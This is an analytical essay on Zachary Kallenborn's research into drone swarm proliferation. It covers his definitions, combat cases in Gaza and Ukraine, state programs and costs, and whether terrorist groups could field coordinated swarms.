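# Zachary Kallenborn on the spread of drone swarms to states and non-state groups

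## Who Kallenborn is and what he means by a drone swarm

A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust their behavior to pursue a shared objective. Armed forces on several continents are developing swarms for reconnaissance, attacking air defenses and hunting submarines, and Israel and Ukraine have used simple ones in war. Zachary Kallenborn is an American analyst of drone warfare and weapons of mass destruction (WMD, a contested category that usually covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons). Since the late 2010s he has written about which governments and armed groups are likely to acquire swarms. He expects small, simple swarms to spread widely, and large or technically demanding ones to spread slowly and to fewer states. He thinks most terrorist groups will struggle with the technology.

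Much of this depends on what counts as a drone swarm. Journalists often use the term for any large group of drones, and by that definition swarms are already common. Kallenborn's definition is stricter, though he has not always kept to it.

### Career and writings

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists Kallenborn as a non-resident adjunct fellow. It also notes a policy fellowship at George Mason University's Schar School and an affiliation with START, a research consortium on terrorism. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes him as a doctoral student in war studies at King's College London and lists his START affiliation as a past one. The US Army has named him a "Mad Scientist", its label for outside contributors on future warfare. In 2020 and 2022 he was a senior consultant at ABS Group, a risk-management company.

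In March 2024 the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, identified Kallenborn as lead researcher at Looking GlassUSA, a consulting and investment firm for drones and counter-drone systems. This role is relevant to his work on proliferation because such a firm stands to gain when governments worry about drones and buy defenses against them. However, he is calmer about the pace of the spread in his 2024 articles than in those of 2021, when he was already urging governments to expand their counter-swarm work. By August 2025 his biography at the Modern War Institute no longer mentioned the firm.

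He came to study swarms through his work on unconventional weapons. His main early co-author was Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar at the Middlebury Institute in Monterey who had advised the Pentagon on nuclear, chemical and biological defense. They wrote "Swarming Destruction" for the *Nonproliferation Review* and a shorter version, "Drones of Mass Destruction," for the website War on the Rocks. On May 6, 2020, the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies published Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, in which he defines his terms most fully. The Modern War Institute published a condensed version of his argument on May 28. In that article, he argues that some swarms are WMD and asks the United States to limit their spread, but he says little about how they would spread.

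In 2021 he wrote a warning for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (April 5), a response to Israel's use of a swarm (July), and a typology of the drones inside a swarm (December). "InfoSwarms", published in the Army War College journal *Parameters* in 2022, covers jamming and hacking. The same year he, Bleek and the terrorism scholar Gary Ackerman published "A Plague of Locusts?", a study of terrorism that uses several drones at once. The three summarized it in *Swarming Terror* (2022).

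Kallenborn first devoted a work to proliferation in 2024, with "The Plague Beckons," a chapter in a volume from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, and the journal *Global Policy*. He adapted the chapter into the Modern War Institute article of March 20, 2024, and the foundation published a later version as a brief, *A Plague on the Horizon* (2024), on October 22. In June 2025 he returned to non-state groups in *From Autonomy to Swarms* (2025), written with John Sullivan.

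### What counts as a swarm

Kallenborn uses "drone" to mean any unmanned platform on land, at sea, in the air or in space. He prefers "drone" to the Pentagon's newer "uncrewed" because drones do have crews, as he pointed out in his 2025 Modern War Institute article. Three or four people typically run a small attack quadcopter in Ukraine, and at least 171 supported a single combat air patrol of the much larger MQ-9A Reaper, according to a 2012 count.

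The original definition, from War on the Rocks, requires several unmanned platforms or weapons to pursue a shared objective and to alter their behavior autonomously "based on communication with one another". It does not depend on how many drones there are, how close together they fly or whether they are of the same type, so even three drones can be a swarm.

The difference is mostly software. In his *Bulletin* article, *Meet the Future Weapon of Mass Destruction, the Drone Swarm*, Kallenborn describes building a swarm as "fundamentally a programming problem". The drones need protocols for sharing information, a way to manage conflicts between them, and task-allocation algorithms, which assign jobs to individual drones. Kallenborn noted that once somebody has written the algorithms, others can copy them easily. Some designs give one drone the lead, while others spread the decisions across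 the whole network. A swarm may also be able to reorganize itself when it loses members, a property known as self-healing.

The December 2021 Modern War Institute typology lists five roles for drones in a swarm: attack, sensor, communication, decoy and mothership. One drone can fill several. A sensor drone that spots a vehicle might call in other sensor drones to confirm it, then pass the location to an attack drone. Decoys draw fire, communication drones relay signals around jamming, and a mothership carries the other drones to the battlefield.

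Kallenborn's later definitions vary in strictness. The October 2024 brief defines swarms as "multiple unmanned systems capable of coordinating their actions to accomplish shared objectives". This omits communication, although Kallenborn adds further on that drones in a swarm communicate by definition. In *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021), written for the news site Defense One, he set a stricter standard, in which the drones make collective decisions and some form of artificial intelligence guides a militarized swarm. A year later, in an interview about *InfoSwarms* (2022), he required only "some level of communication and coordination", which he thought was "a pretty simple thing" at the basic level.

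These differences affect any count of swarms. The 2024 brief lists eleven states with swarm programs under development, and one of its sources for that list is a news story about Korean Air using drone swarms to inspect its planes. A reader who treats the number as a count of military capabilities will overestimate how far the technology has progressed.

### Drones en masse, and swarming as a tactic

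People most often confuse drone swarms with what Kallenborn calls "drones en masse," many drones used at once without autonomous communication between them. One or more people coordinate the drones instead, either live or by programming their behavior beforehand. The 2020 Air Force study gives three reasons why this distinction matters.

The first is human attention. A person flying several drones must keep them from colliding while carrying out the mission. Kallenborn and his co-authors cite an estimate by the researchers Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell that performance falls steeply beyond about four drones per pilot. A swarm reduces the operator's load because the drones handle part of the coordination. The argument is strongest when swarms are compared with piloted groups, because preprogrammed drones need little attention in flight. However, preprogrammed drones cannot react to anything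 their programmer did not foresee.

Drones en masse are less vulnerable than a swarm. An enemy can jam the link between operator and drone in either case, but a swarm also relies on links between the drones and on control algorithms that an enemy may learn to exploit. Kallenborn suggested that routing everything through a central hub would reduce this exposure, but it would also reduce range and responsiveness and make the hub a target. In the 2022 interview, he left open how badly jamming would hurt a given swarm, since a swarm with a single leader would fail differently from a decentralized one.

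The last reason, and the most important for proliferation, is technical difficulty. Anyone with the money can buy commercial drones and launch them together. Getting them to communicate and change their behavior without a human is, in the study's words, "a significant technical challenge", especially for non-state groups. A rise in mass drone attacks is therefore poor evidence that swarms are spreading. But according to the same study, the barriers are low enough that engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built some of the first swarms. Kallenborn spent the next four years working out how to reconcile these two claims about difficulty.

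He also distinguishes drone swarms from the tactic of swarming. The strategists John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt use "swarming" for a coordinated attack on a point from all directions, in repeated pulses of force or fire. Mongol horse archers did this in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Drone swarms suit the tactic well because their drones can disperse and concentrate quickly, but a drone swarm doesn't have to use it and may instead map a flood or search for a submarine.

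### Three cases

According to Intel's *Record Breaking Drones Kick Off PyeongChang 2018*, 1,218 of the company's drones formed the Olympic rings and a snowboarder in a choreographed, pre-recorded display shown at the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. The arms-control researcher Maaike Verbruggen (2021) explained in *Drone swarms* that each drone followed a programmed pattern and did not interact with the others. By Kallenborn's rule, they were therefore drones en masse, although they looked like the largest swarm ever flown.

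Yet Kallenborn's 2020 study gives this show as an example of the complex behavior that communication makes possible. His Modern War Institute article of the same month again cites Intel's shows, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018, as evidence of how easily swarms scale. Those figures show that a company can fly thousands of drones on a script, but they are little evidence that it can solve the harder problem of getting thousands of drones to respond to one another. By April 2021 he was more careful, and described a Chinese record of 3,051 drones as "pre-programmed".

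Groups of remotely controlled drones are easier to classify. Press reports called a Turkish attack on a Syrian military convoy a "swarm", but people were flying the aircraft remotely, and Verbruggen cites an expert who called it a mass coordinated attack instead. Kallenborn was equally strict about the ten crude drones that Syrian rebels used against a Russian base in January 2018, which he said were launched "en masse". When Ukraine hid 117 quadcopters in trucks and sent them against five Russian airbases in 2025, Kallenborn and Sullivan called it a "mass drone attack".

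Russia's long-range barrages are harder to classify. In 2026 Janes, the defense publisher, reported a Ukrainian colonel's view that these "combination attacks" differ from a swarm, even though some of the munitions carry radios that form a network for command and control. By Kallenborn's definition, the colonel is right if the radios only relay an operator's orders, but at least part of the barrage is a swarm if one munition changes course because of what another has detected.

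The example Kallenborn returns to most often is Israel's use of drones over Gaza during the fighting with Hamas in May 2021. Israeli forces flew a small number of drones made by Elbit Systems. The drones coordinated their searches, helped expose hiding places and sent what they found to an app, which combined it with other intelligence. Using the drones alongside mortars and ground-based missiles, Israeli forces reportedly struck "dozens" of targets miles from the border. In Defense One, Kallenborn called this the first "true drone swarm" in combat. He added that it was not particularly sophisticated and that nothing indicated the drones had decided whom to kill.

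The verdict is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Kallenborn conceded in the December 2021 Modern War Institute article that "not much is known about the event", and in 2022 he guessed that the drones had probably done no more than coordinated searches. If each drone simply covered a sector an operator had assigned it, the group would fail his test for a swarm, and the public accounts he relied on do not rule that out. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert quoted by UAS Vision, thought it unclear whether these were the world's first swarm attacks, though he considered them a significant milestone.

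In October 2024, Kallenborn wrote that only Israel had a drone swarm that had been used in combat. That is no longer true. The Cipher Brief, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Ukrainian units have used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones in each deployment.

### Armed, fully autonomous swarms

Kallenborn defines a narrower type of swarm, the armed, fully autonomous drone swarm, or AFADS. "Fully autonomous" means the weapon both moves and selects its targets without human control. An armed swarm that steers itself but lets a person choose the targets is therefore not an AFADS, and neither was Israel's swarm over Gaza.

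According to the 2020 study, only this subset qualifies as WMD, because it could kill on a mass scale and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Kallenborn sometimes omits this qualifier. In the abstract of a handbook chapter, *Swarming Drones*, he writes that "drone swarms are new weapons of mass destruction". By his own definitions, that would include unarmed swarms, such as a set of quadcopters surveying a field.

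### From "virtually inevitable" to "erratic"

Kallenborn's early forecasts were sweeping. He and Bleek expected the barriers to entry to fall "almost inevitably" as the technology matured. In April 2021 he called global proliferation "virtually inevitable", based on one example. In October 2016 the Pentagon had released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California, where they gathered into a formation, crossed a test battlefield and regrouped. MIT engineering students had designed the system from commercial components, and Kallenborn reasoned that if students could do it, swarms would spread globally. In July 2021 he wrote in Defense One that swarms could be expected soon in conflict zones across the world.

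Perdix is thin evidence for that forecast. MIT's students are hardly typical, as he admitted, and a test over a California range doesn't show that a weapon would work in combat. Two months before him, Verbruggen had argued in the *Bulletin* that even the Perdix team had not yet achieved a full swarm. Most research, she wrote, still took place in simulations or laboratories, and outdoor trials used simplified missions and few drones. In a December 2020 test of the US military's Golden Horde program, only two weapons were fitted for swarming, and the wrong target was hit. Kallenborn acknowledged in his own article that a robust military swarm needed serious design and testing, and that mixing different types of drone was still novel, but he did not forecast a slower spread as a result.

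The March 2024 article for the Modern War Institute predicts that proliferation will be "erratic" and will take "years or even decades", and the October brief warns against expecting it to be "even or immediate". Perdix appears in both, but it supports a narrower claim than before, that a *simple* swarm requires fairly modest skill. A swarm of Reapers or stealth aircraft would require everything those aircraft require, plus the ability to swarm. By 2024 Kallenborn had also begun to ask whether every state would want a drone swarm.

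Kallenborn's view changed less than the quotations suggest, since the spread of swarms can be inevitable and still take decades. He stopped expecting swarms to arrive everywhere soon, but in 2024 he still advised Washington to assume that the simplest kind would spread worldwide.

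## Why some states will acquire swarms and others will not

In his October 2024 brief, Kallenborn treats drone swarms like any other military innovation. A state adopts them if it wants them, can pay for them, and can change how its forces recruit, train and fight to use them. He expects swarms to spread unevenly because countries differ on all three conditions, which he groups into demand and supply.

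### What a state gains and risks

Swarms let a state attack in large numbers at low cost. Kallenborn cites a 2012 master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, in which Loc Pham and co-authors found that eight drones were enough to overwhelm a destroyer and that four would typically hit it. Large numbers also use up an enemy's missiles and tie down its defenses. Ukraine shot down Russia's Shahed attack drones at a high rate, but it still had to protect its infrastructure with air defenses it could have used at the front.

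He expects swarms to save labor as well, since people would only launch, supervise and maintain them. General John Murray of the US Army Futures Command said of drones that coordinate with one another, "There is no human who will be able to keep up with that." A swarm can also combine capabilities, with a couple of drones jamming a target while others strike it from several directions. Swarms suit many missions, from tracking submarines to exhausting the missiles China would use to try to keep American forces at a distance.

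The Shahed example does not fully support Kallenborn's argument, because the 2023 attacks he cites were mass launches and he offers no evidence that the drones coordinated with one another. Russia drained Ukrainian defenses without a swarm, and a government that only wants large numbers of cheap drones can do the same without the difficult software. The case for paying extra for a swarm depends on its other benefits, above all the drones' ability to react together to unexpected events.

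Kallenborn sets four drawbacks against these benefits. One is unease about remote warfare. Germany, for example, allowed its forces only unarmed drones until April 2022, when the war in Ukraine led it to change its policy. Another is unreliability. Changing a single pixel has led an image-recognition system to label a stealth bomber a dog, and because drones in a swarm share information, one that mistakes a school bus for a tank may lead the others to make the same mistake. A swarm might also gather accurate data but draw the wrong conclusion about where the enemy is. Enemies can make these problems worse with jamming, decoys and camouflage, and Kallenborn thinks it will be extremely difficult to certify a large swarm for use in such conditions.

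The last drawback is logistics. An army with a swarm of 10,000 drones has to carry it to the battlefield, perhaps on a mothership that an enemy can sink or shoot down with the drones aboard. It also has to replace the drones it loses. In an abstract for a handbook chapter, Kallenborn writes that swarms "require a strong sustaining industrial base".

Kallenborn concedes in a note to the brief that the weight of each factor varies from state to state, and he does not estimate the weights for any country, so his model is better at explaining a state's decision than predicting it. The balance of these factors can also shift quickly, as it did in Germany. Three years after the country dropped its objection to armed drones, its military was testing AI-controlled drones from the manufacturer Quantum Systems, according to The Cipher Brief.

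### Building, buying, copying and stealing

A drone swarm requires drones, payloads such as sensors or bombs, control stations, and a swarm management system, meaning the algorithms, software and any special hardware that make separate drones act as a group. A military that already operates drones lacks mainly the management system. In 2020 the think tank New America counted 38 states with armed drone programs and 28 more developing them.

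Kallenborn thought in 2024 that most states would have to develop swarming capability themselves in the short term. They would develop the algorithms, write code to adapt them to a particular drone, add the payloads and test the result. Published research supplies basic algorithms, and universities, including foreign ones, can help with the rest. He cites press reports from June 2023 that Iran had worked with British scientists on using lasers to communicate within a swarm.

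States can also copy or steal the technology. Cheap drones that an army expects to lose will fall into enemy hands, and the enemy can take them apart. Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011 and built its own version, and China appears to have used stolen data on the F-22 fighter and the MQ-9 Reaper drone in its own weapons. Kallenborn adds that a state still needs the skill to use what it steals. His examples are mostly about aircraft, whereas the hard part of a swarm is code, which may be harder to recover from a damaged drone than the shape of its wings.

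Buying a swarm requires a willing seller. In October 2024, Kallenborn believed that only Israel had a combat-tested swarm, so he concluded that nobody else could supply one if Israel refused. Yet his March article for the Modern War Institute reports that in April 2022 Britain chose the UK branch of Elbit Systems, the Israeli company that made the drones used over Gaza, to provide five autonomous swarms of six drones each. Britain may not have been buying the same system, but at least one close ally of the United States had already found a supplier.

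### Simple and advanced swarms

Kallenborn expects that how fast swarms spread will depend on the kind states want. A simple swarm consists of small, similar aerial drones with basic coordination. An advanced swarm is large, mixes drone types, operates in several domains, or uses expensive aircraft.

Kallenborn relies on two examples of simple swarms. Around 2015, a team at the Naval Postgraduate School built a swarm of fifty aircraft from commercial parts. The aircraft communicated over Wi-Fi, and the team had to keep their signals from interfering with one another, build a command system and give the operators an interface. The other is Perdix, which MIT students designed for the Pentagon.

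Kallenborn has described the Navy project in different ways. In his 2020 Air Force study, he wrote that he could find no commercial software for true swarms, and cited the school's open-source autopilot program as an example of software for flying drones *en masse*. The two accounts are compatible if the team added its own communication between drones to that program. In that case, the open-source software covered only the easier part of the work, and the project still needed skilled researchers for the rest.

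The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are at the other extreme. These drones would escort F-22 and F-35 fighters, and the service reportedly wants them to be able to swarm. Kallenborn's 2024 Modern War Institute article gives an estimated price of $20.5 million to $27.5 million each, compared with "a few thousand dollars" for a hobbyist drone. If a hobbyist drone costs $3,000, fifty cost $150,000. Fifty of the combat drones cost between $1.03 billion and $1.38 billion, roughly 7,000 to 9,000 times as much.

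The sum leaves out integration, testing and the replacement of losses, which matter most for the cheapest swarms. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that makes swarm software, had raised $17.9 million by October 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), about 120 times the price of the fifty hobbyist drones. That money paid for much more than one swarm, and a state could license such software for less, but the comparison suggests that the aircraft are a small part of the real cost. Kallenborn cites a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, an army loses fifty in under four hours, and replacing all 10,000 at $3,000 each would cost $30 million a month.

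Price alone does not decide the tier either. The money for one combat drone would buy more than 6,800 hobbyist drones, but the buyer would still have to make them work together. According to the 2020 study, the main limit on a swarm's size is the capacity to manage the information its members exchange. If every drone communicates with every other, a swarm of *n* drones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Three drones have three links, fifty have 1,225, and 2,018 have about two million. Designers can avoid most of these links by having each drone communicate only with its neighbors or with a leader, but some drones will then act on old or partial information.

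Intel's light shows were poor evidence that swarms are easy to scale, although Kallenborn used them that way in his May 2020 article for the Modern War Institute. A scripted show has no links between drones to manage, so its designers don't face the problem that limits a swarm. Kallenborn recognized this difference in an endnote to a study he published the same month, where he wrote that the preprogrammed drones at the 2018 Olympics were "not true drone swarms" and only illustrate what swarms could do.

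### What civilian companies sell

Civilians can buy some simple swarms. In 2022 the American company Red Cat Holdings announced the 4-Ship, a package of six drones for surveying and aerial photography. Four fly at once, and the other two take over when batteries run low. In February 2024 the Russian manufacturer Geoscan released a starter kit of ten quadcopters that buyers can use to practice with algorithms for collective navigation and search.

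Kallenborn expects the civilian market for drone swarms to stay small. Environmental monitoring, safety inspections and light shows might benefit from swarming but do not require it, and US aviation rules require a waiver to fly several drones at once, which will deter hobbyists. He also doubts that an army could use civilian products without changing them. Four unarmed drones could scout for a small unit, but a civilian control system does not have to release bombs or cope with jamming and false GPS signals, so a military buyer would have to modify or replace it.

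Even so, Kallenborn thinks commercial swarms matter for proliferation because companies train engineers and refine algorithms that armed forces can later use. This is plausible, and the Geoscan kit is a better example than the 4-Ship because customers buy the kit to learn how to program a swarm, whereas a survey company buys the 4-Ship to take pictures. However, he does not trace any military swarm to a civilian product.

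### The case that industry and organization limit the spread

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made the best-known argument that advanced drones will spread slowly. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they studied loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft. They concluded that building these systems takes laboratories, test sites, factories and experience that countries cannot easily borrow from other fields, and that armed forces also need the organization and infrastructure to use them. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled.

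The Gillis' most telling case is France, whose government funded several attempts from the late 1990s to imitate American and Israeli long-range surveillance drones. All of them failed, and in 2013 France decided to buy the American Reaper, they write in The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016). They also compare counting a country's drones to counting its trains without asking how much railroad it has. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they estimate that one high-end drone needs a ground staff of 300 to 600 highly skilled people. They add that Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but worked out how to exploit them fully only after its poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006.

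Kallenborn accepts this for advanced systems. He cited the Gillis in 2020 when he wrote that sophisticated military drones require significant industrial, organizational and infrastructural capacity, and again in 2024 on the constraints on who can make drones. But he thinks many states could acquire simple swarms and that these could matter in war, whereas the Gillis thought cheap drones would spread but have little effect. They wrote in The Diplomat that reliance on drones by poor countries or armed groups "will not promote regional instability or conflict". They also expected drone wars between states to remain infeasible in the near future.

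The war in Ukraine has contradicted the Gillis on both points. They doubted Iranian drones in particular, describing Iran as having a long history of producing fake military platforms, but six years later Russia was using Iran's Shaheds against Ukrainian infrastructure. By 2025, drones were causing 70 to 80 percent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. The Gillis maintained their broader view in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), written with three co-authors, which treats air warfare as an enduring contest between hiding and finding.

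Their emphasis on organization has proved more accurate than their dismissal of cheap drones. To fight as it does, Ukraine needed hundreds of new companies, trained crews and a steady supply of replacements, which few states could improvise in peacetime. In *The Art of Swarming*, a study for CSIS, Jensen (2026) likewise argues that swarms can make offensives effective again when an army pairs them with a clear operational concept. A poor state may find it easier to buy fifty coordinated quadcopters than to work out how to use them.

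### State programs

Kallenborn's 2024 count of eleven states with swarm programs was out of date when he published it. He cites four news stories for the list: three from 2021 and the one about Korean Air's plane inspections. The list includes India, although Verbruggen had noted in February 2021 that the drones in a recent Indian demonstration did not interact. It leaves out Britain, which Kallenborn had named in 2020 as developing swarms.

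More recent lists are longer. CEPA's *Drone Swarms Herald an Age of Excitement and Angst* includes Britain and Iran among the countries pursuing the technology. In late 2025, The Cipher Brief added Germany and Sweden, where the defense company Saab has developed a program to let soldiers control 100 drones at once. With Ukraine, that makes at least sixteen states. But the total still combines weapons programs with research grants, and it is little help in judging which states could use a swarm in a war.

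The United States and China are working on the most ambitious designs. The Pentagon has hired Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to produce prototype software for coordinating "hundreds or thousands" of drones. Its research agency, DARPA, has said the country could deploy swarms of up to 1,000 armed drones by 2027. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes an earlier DARPA program whose goal was for one pilot to steer 250 drones through a mock city. In November 2024 China unveiled the Jiu Tian, an 11-ton drone that can reportedly carry up to 100 smaller ones more than 4,000 miles.

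These are goals and prototypes. In 2022, Chinese researchers flew a group of drones through a bamboo forest, but the drones faced no enemy fire or jamming. In 2025, Samuel Bendett, a military drone analyst at the research organization CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the components of a battlefield swarm existed but that "none of it has really come together yet", and Mike Studeman, a former commander of the US Office of Naval Intelligence, said true swarms were "probably a bridge too far" for complex operations. Their doubts fit Kallenborn's forecast for the advanced tier.

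### Swarms in combat

Public reports describe the combat use of swarms by Ukraine since 2024 and by Israel in 2021, though the evidence for Israel's use is thin. Other armies may have used them. The Wall Street Journal revealed Ukraine's swarm attacks only in September 2025, after they had gone on for much of a year, so a lack of reports about another country is weak evidence that it has no swarms. Russia, for example, is trying to develop them.

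The Journal's account, which Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces in part, describes a common operation in which a reconnaissance drone and two drones carrying small bombs attack a Russian trench. An operator gives them an area to search and orders the attack when they find the enemy. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones decide among themselves which one drops its bombs and when. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, they base this on distance, battery power and remaining munitions. The group meets Kallenborn's test for a swarm, but it is not one of the fully autonomous swarms he classes as WMD because a person orders the strike.

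Ukraine's swarms are small. A Ukrainian officer told the Journal that he typically flew three drones, within a reported range of three to eight. Swarmer had tested its software with up to 25. The company later told UNITED24 Media that real deployments had involved more than ten and that it was aiming for 100. Swarmer says its software can manage up to 690 drones in a swarm, but no report shows anyone flying that many in combat.

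Even groups this small produce the promised saving in labor. The typical group of three drones needs an operator, a planner and a navigator, or one person per drone, while a single attack quadcopter in Ukraine usually needs three or four people. But the drones cannot take evasive action when fired at.

In a widely repeated claim, Swarmer put its combat missions at more than 82,000 by October 2025 and more than 100,000 by February 2026. In its November results, the company still gave the figure as more than 100,000 missions that its software had "supported" since April 2024 (Swarmer, 2026). It does not say there how many of these involved drones coordinating with one another, so the total cannot be taken as a count of swarm attacks. Its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, has been more cautious in interviews. He reserves the word "swarm" for leaderless groups in which every drone has full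 information about all the others, and he acknowledges that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*). In spring 2026 the company was still working to bring groups of ten or more small attack drones into operational use.

### What a state can now buy

Kallenborn predicted that buying a swarm would become more feasible as the technology matured, and it has. One to two dozen Ukrainian companies are working on swarms, according to Kryzhanivska. Swarmer licenses its swarm management software to drone makers and system integrators. It designs the software to work with drones from different manufacturers, so a customer that already has drones can buy it separately.

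Swarmer has sold little so far. Its revenue in 2025 was only $309,920, nearly all of it from one customer, though it raised about $15 million when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in March 2026, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary* (2026). In November, while acquiring the ground-robot maker Ratel Robotics, Swarmer (2026) announced that it intended to sell complete systems as well as software. Complete systems would suit the states Kallenborn thought least able to build a swarm, provided they can also train crews and replace the drones they lose.

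## Whether non-state groups could acquire swarms

Some armed groups have their own money, engineers and territory, so they might manage a simple swarm if a poor state can. Kallenborn considered this possibility before he wrote about states. *A Plague of Locusts?* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek 2023), first published online in May 2022, assesses the threat of terrorist attacks with several drones, whether or not the drones coordinate.

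The paper is theoretical. The first half reviews research on terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, airpower, and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second half considers which groups would want to attack with several drones and which would be able to. The authors call this assessment preliminary.

### Why most groups would struggle

Terrorists would find it easier to buy a large number of drones than to fly them. Kallenborn and colleagues note in their summary of the study that a terrorist could order fifty online. Cummings and Mitchell estimated in 2008 that one pilot could control at most about four drones, so fifty would need 13 pilots, and most terrorist cells have only a handful of members. A large organization could train that many people, though it would still have trouble coordinating them. Kallenborn and colleagues think it "all but impossible"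 for a small cell or a lone attacker.

Software can instead take over some of the piloting. With modest automation, the drones share data about obstacles and keep their distance from one another, so one pilot can manage more of them. A fully autonomous swarm needs no pilot, but building one requires skills beyond ordinary drone flying, such as combining data from many sensors and writing swarming algorithms.

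A group that could do all this might still choose not to. Affordable drones carry only small payloads, and the authors ask why terrorists would not use a truck bomb instead, as the Oklahoma City bombers did. According to a published summary of the full study, Kallenborn and colleagues list precision, publicity, the potential for mass casualties and lower risk to the attackers among the attractions of using several drones. They also cite drawbacks, including the skills required, a steep learning curve and the risk of failure. On this reasoning, most groups will find swarms too difficult or not worth the effort, except those with unusual resources or government backing.

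The figure of 13 pilots is only a rough guide. One person can handle more drones when the drones are more automated, and they are more automated now than in 2008. But Ukraine's attack quadcopters take at least three people each, and at that rate fifty drones would take 150 people. The summary also lists only two options for terrorists, more pilots or technology that integrates the drones. It omits drones that follow instructions set before launch, which Kallenborn had included two years earlier in his definition of drones en masse. The arithmetic shows that a small cell cannot pilot fifty drones, but it does not rule out the cell launching fifty preprogrammed ones.

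### Which groups, and by what route

Kallenborn and his co-authors judged jihadists and other Middle Eastern militants the most likely to use several drones together. They named the Islamic State, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all of which had already used single drones. They thought such groups could develop the capability themselves, receive it from a state, or steal it, either physically or through a cyberattack.

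State sponsorship has so far been the most successful way for non-state groups to acquire drones. In his October 2024 brief, Kallenborn notes that Iran helped Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis acquire them. *On the Horizon*, a March 2025 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, traces this history back to 2004, when Hezbollah flew what was probably an Iranian-designed drone over northern Israel. The article attributes the long-range drones that set the Houthis apart from other groups mainly to Iranian support. It also cites reports that Ukrainian intelligence sent about 150 drones and 20 operators to Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the rebel group that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024. A group without Iran's backing may therefore find another sponsor.

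The Islamic State adapted commercial drones without a sponsor. It ran a centralized program and held territory where it could experiment with little opposition, a freedom few terrorist groups have.

None of this history involves swarms, but a sponsor could pass on swarm software more easily than aircraft because, as Kallenborn points out, the software would fit on a thumb drive. Iran is pursuing swarms, but there is no public evidence that it has given swarm software to an ally. The software's small size also makes it easier to steal. As with states, though, theft would mostly help groups that already have capable engineers, and those groups have the best chance of developing a swarm themselves.

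All four groups named in the study have controlled territory and run something like an army. Their resources are closer to those of a poor state than those of a terrorist cell. Kallenborn's doubts that the average group could acquire swarms are therefore consistent with his expectation that simple swarms will spread widely among governments.

### Mosul and Syria

The early cases show how much a group can do with drones without a swarm. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said in 2017 that twelve "killer bees" had been overhead at one point during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul the previous year. These were commercial quadcopters that the Islamic State had armed. In his 2020 Air Force study, Kallenborn adds that the group carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month of the battle. The twelve drones were not necessarily coordinated, since several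 pilots could have been flying them independently, and neither account mentions communication between the drones.

The other case is the attack on Russian forces in Syria on the night of January 5, 2018. Kallenborn counted 13 drones and two bases in the Air Force study, but ten drones and one base in his article for the Modern War Institute the same month. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization, ten drones attacked the Khmeimim airbase and three attacked the naval facility in Tartus. Both of Kallenborn's counts are right, but the article leaves out Tartus.

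The damage is harder to establish. Russia said it had stopped every drone, while the Free Alawite Movement, which claimed responsibility, said it had destroyed an air-defense missile launcher. Kallenborn found no independent confirmation of the group's claim and warned that both sides had reasons to exaggerate or lie. The attackers' identity was also uncertain at the time. The South China Morning Post's *Mysterious drone swarm attacks military base in Syria, exposing Russian vulnerability* reported Moscow's allegation that the United States had supplied the technology, which Washington denied.

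Many reports called the attack a swarm. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* rejects the label, comparing the drones to wind-up toys that could not work together, and notes that even the Russian general who briefed the press avoided the word. Kallenborn agreed, and in the Air Force study he called the attack "at best" the only real example of drones en masse. That was too strict even when he wrote it, because in September 2019 drones had struck two Saudi oil installations and forced the country to suspend more than half its daily output. The Houthis claimed that attack, though later evidence pointed to Iran.

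### Whether AI removes the barrier

The study's argument depends on coordination software remaining difficult to write or obtain, which several later writers doubt. *On the Horizon* describes terrorist drone use as long periods of stability broken by bursts of change. The Islamic State caused one such burst in the mid-2010s, and most other groups have copied its methods since. The paper predicts that the war in Ukraine will cause the next burst, which will include swarm tactics. *Moving Targets*, a July 2025 article also from the Combating Terrorism Center, adds that as drones become autonomous, one terrorist could in principle activate dozens of them without skilled pilots. The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* makes the same point about secretive networks, which have trouble coordinating many pilots and would no longer need to.

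Kallenborn gave this view some support. In his March 2024 article for the Modern War Institute, he wrote that a simple swarm is "not necessarily all that difficult" and that the basic knowledge is not necessarily hard to acquire. But his examples were teams from the Naval Postgraduate School and MIT, and what they can manage may be far beyond a terrorist cell. He compares poor states with a lone terrorist who could build a crude drone in a garage but not a Predator, and does not say in the article which armed groups could build a simple swarm.

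Autonomy is also different from swarming. Dozens of autonomous drones that don't coordinate with one another are still drones en masse. Such drones don't disprove the claim that swarms are difficult, but they do undermine the claim that a large attack needs many pilots, because the limit of four drones per pilot no longer matters much if each drone can find its own way.

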